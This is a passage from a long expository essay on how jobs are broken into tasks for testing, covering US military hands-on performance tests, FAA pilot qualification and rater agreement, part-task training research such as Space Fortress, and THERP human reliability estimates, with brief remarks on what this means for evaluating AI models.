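The researchers then shortened the lists. For Navy radio operators, two senior trainers and 17 supervisors reduced 500 tasks to 124, from which the Navy eventually chose 22. The Marine Corps had about four hours for its basic infantry test. Testing one duty area in full would have taken 368 minutes, two-thirds of it spent digging a hole, so the Marine Corps left out the digging, which seems sensible. Every other service removed all live firing, which is harder to defend. As a result, the Army's tasks under "to shoot" included loading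 and maintaining weapons but not shooting them. The National Research Council was uneasy that the services had partly defined each job by what they could conveniently test.

### Choosing tasks by judgment or at random

A military job can contain up to 800 tasks, and a test lasting six to eight hours has room for 15 to 30. Most of the researchers let experts choose the tasks, arguing that a random draw could miss something essential and that officials wouldn't trust a test that didn't look like the job. Experts could also pick tasks of medium difficulty, which spread out people's scores and make a correlation with the entrance exam easier to find.

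The National Research Council preferred to draw tasks at random within each category of work. If every task has a known chance of selection, testers can generalise from the sample to the whole job with a known margin of error, which they can't do when experts choose the tasks. Experts may also favour the part of the job they supervised most recently. In the Army and the Navy, panels of experts disagreed substantially about which tasks were important. Only the Marine Corps drew its tasks at random, giving subtasks that involved more kinds of action a higher chance of selection.

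The Council checked how far the experts' selection of tasks differed from a random sample. On average, 36% of radio operators had performed a given task on the full list of 124, compared with 60% for the 22 tasks on the test. The percentages for the full list have a standard deviation of 21.5, so the averages of random samples of 22 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 21.5 ÷ √22, or 4.6. The average for the experts' sample was about five of these standard deviations above the full-list average, whereas only one random sample in twenty would be more than two away in either direction. Allowing for the Navy's categories of work reduces the difference to about three standard deviations.

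The experts had therefore favoured common tasks. The tasks they chose were also slightly less complicated than average and hardly more important, even though the Navy wanted to select partly for importance to the mission. Favouring common tasks may do little harm if the test is meant to show whether sailors can do their daily work. It would matter more in a test for a rare event, such as a reactor accident or an attack, where few people may ever have performed the hardest steps.

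The Council also suggested a compromise in which a computer would draw many random samples and discard the unrepresentative ones. Experts could then veto perhaps a tenth of the rest, and the computer would pick one of the remaining samples at random.

### Scoring step by step

Examiners marked each step "go" or "no go". The visual inspection of the grenade launcher, for example, had ten steps, such as putting the safety on and checking for ammunition. A person's score on a task was usually the percentage of steps they got right, and all steps counted equally. If someone got a step wrong, the examiner corrected it if that was easy and let the person continue, but otherwise stopped the task.

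Suppose a sailor correctly performs nine of the ten steps for starting a pump, and the examiner corrects the other one. The sailor scores 90%, but without the examiner the pump might never have started. The score is therefore a poor predictor of how often the sailor would succeed alone, even though it fairly measures how many steps the sailor can do.

Researchers also had to decide how to combine the task scores. The National Research Council uses the example of a tank crew member who is good at using the radio and navigating but bad at firing the cannon. With invented scores of 95%, 85% and 30%, the average is 70%, which might be a pass. If the rules required at least 60% on every task, the crew member would fail. A mixed rule could let a good navigation score make up for a bad radio score, and a good driving score make up for a bad cannon score, but require competence in each pair. The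 project mostly used averages or sums. These are reasonable when the tasks are fairly separate, but they work badly for a chain of necessary steps, because doing one step well doesn't make up for failing another.

Adding up separate ability scores will also predict performance on a complex task poorly if the task depends on an interaction between those abilities. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) mentions such interactions as one possible reason why realistic work samples predict performance well.

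Even the totals only ranked people against each other, so they could show which of two mechanics was better but not whether either was good enough. The designers avoided tasks that everyone would pass or everyone would fail, since those don't help with ranking. The Council had argued, largely without success, for scores that would show whether a person was competent.

### How much one task reveals about another

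Examiners were a very small source of error. In a Navy study, two retired machinist's mates watched 26 serving ones carry out 11 engine-room tasks, and the two examiners' scores correlated at 0.99. The National Research Council attributes this agreement to the detailed scoring sheets, which left little room for opinion.

The choice of tasks was a much bigger problem, because sailors who did well on one task often did badly on another. The reliability of the ranking depends on the number of tasks, n, roughly as follows:

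reliability = P ÷ (P + I ÷ n)

P is the variance between people's overall levels of performance. I is the variance due to different people being good at different tasks, plus a little leftover error. In the Navy's data, P was 6.3 and I was 27.3 (both in thousandths). With one task, reliability is 6.3 ÷ (6.3 + 27.3), or 0.19. It rises to 0.72 with 11 tasks and to about 0.80 with 18.

A Marine Corps study of 150 infantrymen at two camps found the same pattern. The Marine Corps also found a correlation of about 0.90 when people took the same infantry test twice, but only 0.78 between two versions with different tasks. People seem to have performed fairly consistently on any given task, but to have had different strengths. This makes it harder to test one subtask and draw conclusions about related ones.

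### Written tests against hands-on tests

Written tests are much cheaper, so the services wanted to know whether they could replace hands-on tests. The table shows how hands-on scores correlated with scores on written tests of job knowledge and, where available, with ratings of people's work. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The Navy's ratings are from supervisors.

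| Job | Written test | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Army infantryman | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Army cannon crewman | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Army tank crewman | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Army radio teletype operator | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Army vehicle and generator mechanic | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Army motor transport operator | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Army administrative specialist | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Army medical specialist | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Army military police | 0.37 | 0.28 |
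| Marine assaultman | 0.49 | – |
| Marine machinegunner | 0.61 | – |
| Marine mortarman | 0.55 | – |
| Marine rifleman | 0.52 | – |
| Navy machinist's mate, engine room | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Navy machinist's mate, generator room | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Navy radioman | 0.54 | 0.35 |

In every job that had both, written test scores correlated more strongly than ratings did with hands-on scores. The correlation for written tests was highest for machinegunners, near the top for administrative specialists and lowest for mechanics, so written tests didn't consistently work better for desk jobs. The median correlation was about 0.46, and squaring it shows that only about a fifth of the variation in hands-on scores goes with variation in written scores.

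Part of the gap comes from imperfect measurement. If neither test ranks people consistently, their scores can't agree perfectly even when knowledge and skill do. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For engine-room machinist's mates, the hands-on test had a reliability of 0.72, and the National Research Council assumed 0.85 for the written one:

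0.43 ÷ √(0.72 × 0.85) = 0.55

The psychologist John Hunter had reported figures as high as 0.80, but only after large corrections. Some of the corrections were for range restriction, the tendency of correlations to shrink when everyone in the study has already passed a selection test. The Council warns that such corrections rest on strong assumptions.

The corrected figure estimates how closely knowledge and skill would correlate if we could measure both perfectly, but someone using a written test has only an imperfect score. Correcting only for measurement error in the hands-on test gives 0.43 ÷ √0.72, or 0.51, which is a better guide to how well the actual written test predicts skill.

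### When a written test can stand in

The National Research Council concluded that hands-on and written tests are not interchangeable, although a written test might be an adequate substitute if it led to the same decisions. The military services had to decide which recruits to accept and where to put them, and a rough ranking could be good enough for that.

Predictions about individuals are less reliable. The Council gives an invented example of 400 people whose test scores correlate at 0.40 with their job performance. Of the 100 with high scores, 98 do the job at least adequately, but so do 53 of the 100 with low scores. An employer might be willing to reject all the low scorers, but someone using the test to rule out a dangerous ability would be wrong about more than half of them. These proportions also depend on the difficulty of the job, which 84% of the people in this example do at least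 adequately.

A correlation doesn't show the level of performance either. If everyone's hands-on score fell by half, the correlation with the written test would stay the same, even if nobody could do the job. To translate written marks into practical competence, testers need to give both tests to the same people and set a standard for the practical one.

Written tests also measure skills the job may not require, such as reading and choosing between listed answers. In all 13 Army and Marine Corps jobs with the relevant data, the entrance exam predicted written scores better than hands-on scores, probably in part because the exam and the written tests were both multiple-choice. The average gap between Black and nonminority personnel was about twice as large on the written job tests (0.78 standard deviations) as on the hands-on tests (0.36), though the National Research Council describes these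 data as thin.

Among Marine riflemen, verbal ability was marginally the best predictor of the written score, while technical ability was the best predictor of the hands-on score. A service that relied on the written test might therefore select riflemen for the wrong aptitude.

The Air Force used interviews for tasks that were too dangerous, slow or expensive to test by hand. An examiner took people to the equipment and asked them to explain, step by step, what they would do. Interview scores correlated with scores on the hands-on part of the test at 0.81 for air traffic controllers, but only 0.57 for avionic communications specialists and 0.54 for jet engine mechanics. Much of a controller's job is talking, which may be why the correlation was higher for controllers.

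### What the hands-on test leaves out

The hands-on test is itself a substitute for the job. The National Research Council points out that people took it in peacetime, with an examiner watching, and often did the tasks in an unusual order. Nobody could check the scores against performance in wartime.

Some evidence suggests that the tests measured real skill. Across 23 jobs and about 7,000 people, average scores rose with time in service at every level of aptitude. But scores agreed poorly with ratings, the nearest thing to a measure of everyday work. The Council attributes much of the disagreement to the ratings, which can reflect how much the rater likes the person and may also cover effort and discipline, which the hands-on tests deliberately ignored. That is plausible, but it means the project never showed how well a sample of tasks predicts performance across the whole job.

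The hands-on tests also assessed people one at a time, although much military work depends on teams.

### Scoring an anti-submarine team

In an analysis published in 2000, Annett, Cunningham and Mathias-Jones adapted HTA to deal directly with teamwork in the anti-submarine team of a warship's operations room. The team has to escort a valuable ship, such as a troopship, to a meeting point while watching for submarines. Its main members are a warfare officer in charge, a sonar director and a supervisor who maintains the tactical picture.

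The analysts stopped dividing the task when they reached operations that depended on communication, collaboration or timing between people. For each operation they wrote down a goal, a way to measure success, the teamwork required and a plan. One of the operations is the "chart check", which the team uses when sonar has picked up a possible submarine:

| | Chart check |
|---|---|
| Goal | Establish whether the contact is a known feature, such as a rock, wreck or pipeline |
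| Measure | The team follows the procedures correctly, resolves conflicting information and informs other units |
| Teamwork | The sonar operator tells the sonar director, who confers with the warfare officer. The warfare officer calls for the check. Others plot the position, check radar and look in that direction, and all report back |
| Plan | If the contact matches no known feature, respond to it as a threat; if the information is inconsistent, investigate further |

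Most of these entries describe something an instructor can see or hear, and the analysts built a scoring system from them. If the sonar director never confers with the warfare officer, the instructor can record that failure even if the team happens to identify the contact correctly. The scoring includes the plan and the passing of information from one person to the next. The Job Performance Measurement project had no equivalent for either.

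There is much less evidence that the system worked. Annett says it let instructors support their comments with objective measurements, but gives no figures on whether two instructors would score a team alike, or whether teams with higher scores found more submarines. In an editorial on teamwork, Annett and Stanton say that how a team's processes relate to what it achieves is one of the most important questions. They call the available ways of measuring those processes "rather primitive".

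### From people to AI models

The military correlations describe differences between people, and they may not hold between AI models. A mechanic who knows a lot about engines has usually spent a lot of time repairing them, so knowledge and skill tend to grow together. A language model can learn the contents of repair manuals without that experience. Two models with the same written score could differ greatly in practical ability if, for example, one had far more training in using tools. The correlation could also be higher among models than among people if newer models improve at everything at once. Finding out requires giving the same models both written and hands-on tests.

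Even among people, the correlation depends on who takes the tests. The National Research Council notes that selection can shrink a correlation and, in complicated cases, reverse its sign. For the same reason, scores on a saturated benchmark will be little help in predicting which model is best in practice.

Misuse complicates testing further, because the test-taker may be a novice working with a model's help. Question-based tests of models don't measure what the novice can do, so some researchers also run practical trials of people using AI.

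## Flying: training the parts and checking the whole flight

The American military left most teamwork out of its hands-on tests, but teamwork is hard to leave out of a pilot's test. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, attributes most accidents to errors of judgment, communication and coordination. Its traditional rules set how many hours pilots must train and which manoeuvres they must perform in a check. Since 1990 it has also offered a voluntary alternative, the Advanced Qualification Program. Participating airlines analyse their own pilots' jobs and derive their training and tests from the analysis. They can then depart from the usual hours and manoeuvres if they continue to provide data showing that the result is at least as safe.

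### From a take-off to a list of objectives

The official guidance, the FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2017), includes a sample task list that splits a pilot's job into 11 parts. Most are phases of flight, such as take-off and cruise. Each phase contains tasks, which contain subtasks, which can contain elements. The airline then turns the tasks, subtasks and elements into objectives:

| Level | Example | Type of objective |
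|---|---|---|
| Phase | 2. Take-off | – |
| Task | 2.1 Perform a normal take-off | Terminal |
| Subtask | 2.1.3 Raise the nose and lift off | Supporting |
| Element | 2.1.3.3 Call out that the aircraft is climbing | Enabling |

A terminal or supporting objective states what the pilot must do, under what conditions and to what standard. For example, an objective for lifting off might require the pilot to raise the nose to within a few degrees of a target angle in a gusty crosswind. Enabling objectives cover the knowledge and basic skills a pilot needs first, much like HTA's knowledge requirements. Pilots can often demonstrate this knowledge and these skills in a classroom.

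An inspector can use the numbers to trace each task to the lesson that teaches it and the test that covers it. The military inventories had no system this orderly. The numbering can show that the airline tests everything on its list, but not that the list is complete.

The FAA largely lets the airline decide how detailed the breakdown should be, and has no equivalent of HTA's p × c stopping rule. But it uses similar reasoning to decide how often to test. A task is "critical" if doing it badly would endanger safety, and "current" if pilots do it often enough in ordinary work to stay good at it.

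| | Pilots seldom do it in ordinary work | Ordinary work keeps pilots in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Train or test every pilot each year | Test a sample of pilots each year |
| Not critical | Train or test every pilot every two years | Test a sample of pilots every two years |

Rare, dangerous tasks therefore get the most attention, whereas the Navy's experts favoured common ones. Airlines also grade some rarely practised manoeuvres the first time a pilot attempts them in training, without a briefing, to find out whether skills last from one year to the next. The FAA uses these "first-look" grades mainly to judge retention among pilots as a group, for which grades given after a morning's practice would be much less useful.

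### Why crews must fly the whole flight

Pilots who are learning a new aircraft take several kinds of test. In the FAA's sample timetable, they answer questions about the aircraft's systems on day 10, show that they know the procedures on day 15 and perform individual manoeuvres on day 20. On day 25 they fly a complete simulated flight, called a Line Operational Evaluation. After several days of supervised flying with an airline crew, captains have a final check in a real aircraft on day 32.

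A pilot who has passed the manoeuvres test has already shown most of the technical skills that the simulated flight requires. The FAA wants the simulated flight as well because most accidents come from a chain of errors that builds up until the crew can no longer recover. For example, a crew might enter the wrong altitude in the flight computer. A radio call interrupts the check that would have caught the mistake, and the crew then has to deal with bad weather while flying too low. In a test of separate manoeuvres, the instructor resets the simulator after each one, so mistakes don't carry over to the next.

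The FAA also wants to test crew resource management, which means making good use of the people, equipment and information available. Some parts of it, such as making standard callouts at fixed points in a flight, fit easily into a task list. But a pilot may need to notice at any moment that a colleague is overloaded, or that nobody is watching the fuel. The FAA says such skills "do not fit neatly within a hierarchical list of technical activities". It treats them as a template that applies to every phase of the flight.

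An HTA plan could include a rule such as "if your colleague is overloaded, take over some of the work". But the rule would have to appear in nearly every plan in the tree, and it would be useless to a pilot who couldn't recognise an overloaded colleague.

Airlines build the simulated flight from "event sets", typically six or eight fairly independent stretches of the flight. Each has a trigger that starts the main problem and may also have distractions and other supporting events. In one of the FAA's examples, an Airbus A340 takes off in poor visibility. Shortly afterwards, the crew gets a collision warning and has to change route. The designers rate the difficulty of the take-off at 4, the flight computer at 1 and the collision warning at 3, for a total of 8.

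Adding the ratings assumes that each problem is as hard in combination as it is alone. A collision warning is presumably harder when the crew is already busy with a take-off in cloud, in which case the total of 8 is too low. The FAA's reading list includes a paper called *Do Three Easy Tasks Make One Difficult One?*, so researchers have evidently considered the question.

The pass rules don't allow strong performance on most of the flight to make up for a disaster:

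- Anything that would have caused a crash, serious damage or loss of life means failure, however good the rest of the flight.
- Unsatisfactory performance on more than a quarter of the event sets also means failure.
- With a quarter or fewer, the pilot may repeat the unsatisfactory ones at the end, once each and without coaching, if time permits.

In a flight with eight event sets, a pilot could therefore fail two, repeat both successfully and pass. A simple average would treat a crash as one bad mark in eight. But repeating an event set at the end brings back part of the problem that the whole flight is meant to solve, because the pilot no longer has to cope with everything that led up to it. The FAA asks instructors to recreate similar conditions, which would help if they can do it.

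In *Evaluation of Aircraft Pilot Team Performance*, seventy pilots from two fleets, flying as two-person crews, took both a test of separate manoeuvres and a full simulated flight. The fleets did equally well on the manoeuvres but differed on the simulated flight. The full flight may have revealed a difference that the manoeuvres missed. However, instructors in one fleet judged first officers more on crew skills and gave them more weight in the crew's overall grade, so part of the difference may come from grading. Comparing fleets also doesn't show whether the individual pilots who did best on the manoeuvres did best on the full flight.

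### Do instructors agree about the same flight?

A whole flight is harder to grade than a single manoeuvre. In *As Assessment of Instructor/Evaluator's Inter-rater Reliability*, Goldsmith, Johnson and colleagues showed 28 Delta Air Lines evaluators a 25-minute video of a simulated flight with an engine failure. The evaluators marked which of 29 things the crew had done. According to the people who wrote the grade sheet, the crew had done 23 and omitted six.

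On average, the evaluators agreed with this answer key on 79.6% of the items, but someone who marked all 29 items as completed without watching the video would have scored 79.3%. The evaluators caught 68% of the omissions, all of which that person would have missed, but they also wrongly marked 17% of the completed items as omitted. On the index that researchers use for error prediction on the flight deck, they would score (0.68 + 0.83) ÷ 2, or about 0.76, roughly the score of a student with some training in predicting errors at a vending machine.

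The average correlation between evaluators' marks was only 0.38. The evaluators also gave each event set an overall grade from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 4 (above average). For two of the three event sets, grades for the same flying ranged from 1 to 4. Each evaluator's overall grades mostly matched their own marks, so the evaluators seem to have disagreed more about what the crew had done than about how to grade it.

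Evaluators with more months in the job agreed with the key about as often (79.1% of items) as those with fewer (80.1%). The grade sheet was new, and Goldsmith and colleagues blame some of the disagreement on confusing instructions and ambiguous items. Only 36% of evaluators agreed with the key on one item about procedures after an abandoned landing, and the key may have been wrong. On the other hand, the evaluators only had to watch a video, while in a real test they would also have been running the simulator.

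The Navy's examiners agreed almost perfectly, but their correlation compares total scores for different sailors, whereas Delta's compares ticks for a single crew. The Navy's examiners also watched for physical steps, while Delta's evaluators had to infer from what the pilots said and did whether a crew "anticipates possibility of low fuel".

Airlines try to improve agreement through training. Dismukes, a NASA researcher, describes classes in which new instructors learn to use the grade sheets and practise on videotaped crews. George Mason University's *Scientific Evaluation of Aircrew Performance* reports the results of such training at a regional airline, using an agreement index:

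agreement = 1 − (variance of the ratings ÷ variance expected from random ratings)

The instructors scored 0.86 for agreement on crew skills and 0.85 on technical skills, so they found crew skills no harder to agree on. In the study of two fleets, the instructors were also trained and scored 0.80 on the same index, but their ratings correlated at only 0.54.

The two measures can differ because most crews are competent. Suppose ten instructors grade a crew on a four-point scale, and nine give it a 3 and one a 4. The variance is 0.1, compared with 1.25 for random grades, so the index is 1 − 0.1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.92. If every crew got these grades, with a different instructor giving the 4 each time, the index would stay at 0.92, but the grades wouldn't separate good crews from bad ones. The correlation would show this, because it depends on whether instructors rank performances in the same order.

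Performance also varied between events, as it did between tasks in the Navy. The regional airline's technical ratings had a reliability of 0.66 when the researchers combined 22 of them. By the formula used for the Navy's tests, a single rating would have a reliability of about 0.08, compared with 0.19 for a single Navy task. The reliability may be low partly because the crews were similar. Still, an instructor who saw only one event would have learned very little about how a crew would handle the others.

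Raters can agree with each other and still judge poorly. In *Should we pursue inter-rater reliability or diversity?*, three pairs of airline captains watched the same two video scenarios and sometimes gave similar reasons for different assessments. Training could teach them to give the same grade, but that wouldn't show the grade was right. The FAA requires airlines to collect data on grades and how reliable they are, but accidents are too rare for an airline to check its grades against them.

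### Three ways to divide a skill

Psychologists have studied a related question for longer, namely whether people learn a skill better by practising it in pieces. This is called part-task training, and it bears on testing because both depend on what is lost when a task is divided. Wightman and Lintern (1985), in *Part-Task Training for Tracking and Manual Control*, reviewed the research on skills such as steering and flying, and distinguished three ways to divide them:

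| Method | How it divides the skill | Example from landing an aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Into stretches of time | Practise only the last stretch before touchdown |
| Fractionation | Into components that people normally perform at the same time | Control the aircraft's pitch while the instructor controls its speed |
| Simplification | Into an easier version of the whole | Land with no wind |

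Segmentation had the strongest evidence. In one carrier-landing experiment, trainees first practiced the last stretch of a simulated approach, then started further and further out. They later flew the full approach better than people who had done the same amount of practice on the full approach. This probably worked because the last stretch is the hardest, and people who always start from the beginning get less practice at it. The evidence was weaker for fractionation and mixed for simplification.

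In 1963, James Naylor and George Briggs offered an explanation for why part practice works for some tasks and not others. They distinguished a task's complexity (how demanding each part is) from its organisation (how closely the parts depend on one another). Reading a weather chart and calculating fuel are both demanding, but a pilot can learn either without the other. Controlling pitch and controlling speed are tightly organised, because changing one disturbs the other.

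Naylor and Briggs predicted that as the parts of a task become more demanding, part practice gains an advantage if the task is loosely organised, and whole practice does if it is tightly organised. Their experiment broadly supported this. So difficulty alone is a poor reason to break up a task. For example, juggling three balls is hard, but someone learning to do it can't get far by practising with one.

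*Effectiveness of Part-Task Training and Increasing-Difficulty Training Strategies* (Wickens, Hutchins and colleagues, 2013) is a meta-analysis of many later experiments. Practising the parts separately tended to be worse than practising the whole task when people had to perform the parts at the same time, but not when they performed them one after another. Practising the whole task while shifting attention from one part to another worked well. These results are averages over quite different tasks, and some experiments had the opposite result.

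### Space Fortress

Several of those experiments used Space Fortress, a video game that psychologists built in the early 1980s to study how people learn complex skills. The player has to do several things at the same time, none of them very hard by itself. The player steers a ship that has no brakes and shoots at a fortress that shoots back. The first ten hits have to be spaced out, but the final two shots must come in quick succession. Mines appear, which the player has to identify as friendly or hostile from letters memorised beforehand. Symbols also appear that let the player claim either extra points or extra missiles.

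In 1989, Mané, Adams and Donchin used a task analysis to choose components of the game for players to practise separately. These players did better than players who had practised only the whole game, even though the game seems poorly suited to part practice because so much happens at once. A likely reason is that beginners are too overwhelmed by the full game to learn any of it properly. Once steering becomes automatic, they can give more attention to the mines.

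*The Training of Complex Task Performance* (1989) compared ordinary practice with two methods that the researchers counted as part-task training, in 33 people learning a game. Some drilled separate parts of the game. Others played the whole game but concentrated on a different part at different times. The researchers measured people's scores and how much a second task disrupted their play. According to later accounts, players who had drilled the parts reached higher scores, but players who had practised shifting their attention coped better with the second task. A test of the game alone would have favoured the drills, even though pilots often have to handle other tasks while flying.

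Shifting attention doesn't help everyone, either. In *Training cognitive control in older adults with the Space Fortress game*, Blumen, Gopher and colleagues told some older adults to vary their emphasis and gave others the standard instructions. The standard group had higher total scores, mainly because it collected more bonuses, while the varied-emphasis group was better at destroying the fortress.

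Gopher, Weil and Bareket (1994), in *Transfer of skill from a computer game trainer to flight*, tested whether playing Space Fortress could improve the real flying of Israeli Air Force cadets. They relied on a task analysis, which suggested that the game and flying made similar demands on attention, and didn't claim that the game looked or felt like an aircraft. Two groups of cadets played for ten hours. One group's training concentrated on the skills of the game, and the other's on coping with many demands at once. A matched group didn't play.

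The cadets who had played the game flew better in later test flights. Isegoria's *Cognitive Training* (2013) quotes Daniel Gopher as putting the improvement at 30%, though this figure depends on how instructors scored the flights. Since the comparison group had no game training, the comparison can't show which feature of the training helped. But ten hours on a simple game could hardly have taught the cadets to handle an aeroplane's controls, so they had probably learned something more general about managing attention.

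Gopher argues that a simple game can even be better than an expensive simulator, because learners may pick up sensations in the simulator that don't exist in the aircraft. This suggests that a proxy task may not need to look like the real task if it makes the same demands. However, Gopher's cadets used the game for training. To use it as a test, the air force would also need to know whether the best players become the best pilots, which a group's average improvement doesn't show.

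The successes of part practice also need careful interpretation, because people in these experiments usually had time to put the parts together after practising them separately. A trainee may learn efficiently from separate drills and still be unable to do the whole task on the day the drills end, even though they would pass a test of each part that day.

### What integration skill consists of

Between them, the FAA's scheme and the training experiments point to four abilities that people need in order to combine the parts of a task:

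| Ability | In Space Fortress | On the flight deck |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing attention | Steering while watching for mines | Flying the departure while responding to a collision warning |
| Timing | Spacing out the first ten hits, then firing twice quickly | Raising the wheels once the aircraft is climbing, and not before |
| Setting priorities | Choosing between points and missiles | Deciding who flies and who deals with a fault |
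| Recovering from errors | Regaining control of a drifting ship | Noticing a wrong altitude before it leads to something worse |

The experiments are most informative about dividing attention, which people can't practise if they only ever do one thing at a time. This fits the finding that practising parts separately works worst when the parts must be done at the same time. Tasks done in sequence can also need integration skill. For example, a pilot can raise the wheels correctly but at the wrong moment, or complete every step of a checklist while a more urgent problem gets worse.

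Grades on the FAA's sample five-point scale depend heavily on whether a crew recovers from its errors. A crew that departs from the standard can still get a 3 if it recognises its deviations and corrects most of them, but it gets a 1 or a 2 if it fails to notice or correct them. The military's hands-on scores couldn't show whether a person would have recovered alone, because examiners often stepped in.

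The balance may be different for an AI system. A language model that works through a task one step at a time needs to divide its attention less than a pilot does. Setting priorities and recovering from errors probably matter more, especially in long chains of steps such as the simulated cyberattacks that the UK AI Security Institute uses. A model that makes twice as many mistakes as another could still finish more often if it notices and corrects them.

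## Nuclear control rooms: combining estimates for single steps

Airlines can put crews through a complete simulated flight and count how many pass. Nuclear engineers often need to estimate the chance of a much rarer failure, such as operators not restoring cooling before a reactor core melts. In human reliability analysis, they divide the operators' job into steps, estimate the chance of an error at each step and combine the estimates.

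Most other methods build on the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann set out in 1983 in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. Like HTA, the handbook also has a practical purpose. It is meant to help readers recognise equipment, procedures and policies that make mistakes more likely.

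### From steps to a probability

An analysis with THERP goes roughly like this:

1. Break the operators' job into goals and then into single actions, such as turning a switch.
2. Draw the actions as an event tree, which splits at each action into a success branch and a failure branch.
3. Give each action a human error probability, the chance that someone gets it wrong.
4. Adjust these probabilities for conditions such as stress or confusing labels.
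5. Adjust them again for dependence between actions, and allow for chances to notice and correct a mistake.
6. Multiply the probabilities along each path through the tree, and add up the paths that end in failure.

In an invented example, an operator has to notice an alarm, choose the right procedure and start a pump, with error probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.003. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all three right is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.997, or 0.967, so the operator fails 3.3% of the time. If stress doubles each error probability, the operator fails 6.5% of the time. A supervisor who notices and corrects half of those failures in time would reduce the chance of failure to 3.2%.

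The answer depends on the estimates for single steps, which are hard to get. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission built a newer method on data from plants, simulators, laboratory experiments and other industries, but some of the data are still expert judgments. People tend to be too sure of such judgments. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that when people give a range they think has a 98% chance of containing the true value, the true value falls outside it 20% to 50% of the time. In one experiment, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could go before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and none of the ranges did. If each range had really had a 50% chance and the engineers' errors had been independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been less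 than 1%, but engineers who learn the same methods probably make some of the same mistakes.

### Ten steps at 90%

Suppose a task has ten steps and 90% of people succeed at each. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

Now suppose that success at every step depends only on one ability, such as reading the plant's diagrams. The 90% of people who have this ability complete all ten steps and the others complete none, so 90% finish the task. If instead a different tenth of the people fails at each step, nobody finishes.

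Each of the ten component tests would have a 90% pass rate in all three cases. Testers could tell the cases apart only by giving all ten tests to the same people and checking which tests each person failed.

### Backups that fail together

Shared causes make it more likely that every step succeeds, but also that all of a plant's backups fail together. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because nobody had kept their electrical cables apart. If each system had a one in ten chance of failing (an invented figure) and they failed independently, the chance of losing all five would be only one in 100,000.

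People can be poor backups for the same reason. A second operator who checks the first may have read the same misleading gauge, or may trust a colleague too much to look closely. THERP covers this with five levels of dependence, which analysts choose by considering how closely two actions are related in function, place and time. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five are versions of one formula:

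chance of failing the second action after failing the first = a + (1 − a) × k

Here k is the chance of failing the second action if the first has no influence on it, and a is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. The table shows the results for two operators who each have an error probability of 0.01, where the plant is in trouble only if both fail.

| Dependence | a | THERP's formula | Second operator fails after the first has failed | Both fail |
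|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | k | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19k) ÷ 20 | 0.06 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6k) ÷ 7 | 0.15 | 1 in 660 |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + k) ÷ 2 | 0.505 | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 |

Even low dependence makes a double failure six times as likely. It also limits how much a better checker can help. If the second operator's own error probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the chance that they miss the first operator's mistake falls only from 0.06 to 0.05. Almost all of that 0.05 comes from the assumed value of a.

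THERP's formulas can't make a second failure less likely than k. *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) contrasts the usual positive dependence, in which errors lead to more errors, with negative dependence, in which an error can make the next success more likely. That could happen if a mistake makes an operator more careful.

### Retries and recovery

The product rule also assumes that one failure ends the task. In practice, people often notice a failure and try again. If every step in the ten-step task allows a second, independent attempt, the chance of failing a step falls from 10% to 1%, and the chance of completing the task rises from 35% to 90%.

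The second attempt may not be independent of the first, however. An operator who failed because the procedure was confusing will probably find it just as confusing the second time. The next table applies THERP's levels of dependence to the ten-step task in two ways. In the middle column, people get one attempt at each step, and success on one step makes success on the next more likely. In the right-hand column, people get two attempts at each step, and the second attempt depends on the first, but the steps are independent of each other.

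| Dependence | One attempt per step, dependence between steps | Two attempts per step, dependence between attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 35% | 90% |
| Low | 37% | 86% |
| Moderate | 40% | 79% |
| High | 57% | 57% |
| Complete | 90% | 35% |

Someone who knew only the 90% pass rates could justify choosing any figure in this table. Analysts have to make the same kind of choice when they estimate the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks from the chance of success at each stage.

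A retry also requires someone to notice the failure. If people notice half of their failures and then get an independent second attempt, they complete the task 57% of the time. Some steps don't allow a second attempt, and retries take time. In the Energy Institute's emergency cooling example, the operator had only ten minutes to spare.

### Evidence for the dependence levels

According to Yang and Park, the handbook gave no documented basis for its values of a and recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have nevertheless used them unchanged for more than 40 years.

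Yang and Park tried to estimate a from experiments in which student operators raised the power of a simulated reactor from 2% to 50%. They used students because professionals made hardly any errors on the simplified simulator. If c is the share of people who fail the second action among those who failed the first, the formula above becomes:

a = (c − k) ÷ (1 − k)

For eight pairs of actions, the estimates range from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level. They are only weak evidence that analysts assume too little dependence, because each estimate rests on just one or two students who failed both actions. The table also leaves out any pairs where no student failed both actions, and the estimate for those would be zero.

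The value of k is another problem. Yang and Park took it from a different method, which puts the basic chance of failing an action at 1 in 1,000. Yet a third of the students failed one of the steps. Setting k to a third lowers that step's estimated dependence on an earlier one from 53% to 30%. Yang and Park didn't use the students' failure rates because these may already include the effects of earlier mistakes, so the best value of k could be between 1 in 1,000 and a third.

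They also looked for what makes dependence stronger. It was weaker when the two actions used different parts of the display, but stronger when they called for different kinds of thinking. Yang and Park suggest that a diagnosis followed by an action may be one continuous task. If so, an analyst who separates "deciding" from "doing" might be splitting the job where its parts depend on each other most. The results are preliminary, but they are a reason not to assume that steps are independent because they involve different kinds of thinking.

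### Do the estimates match real errors?

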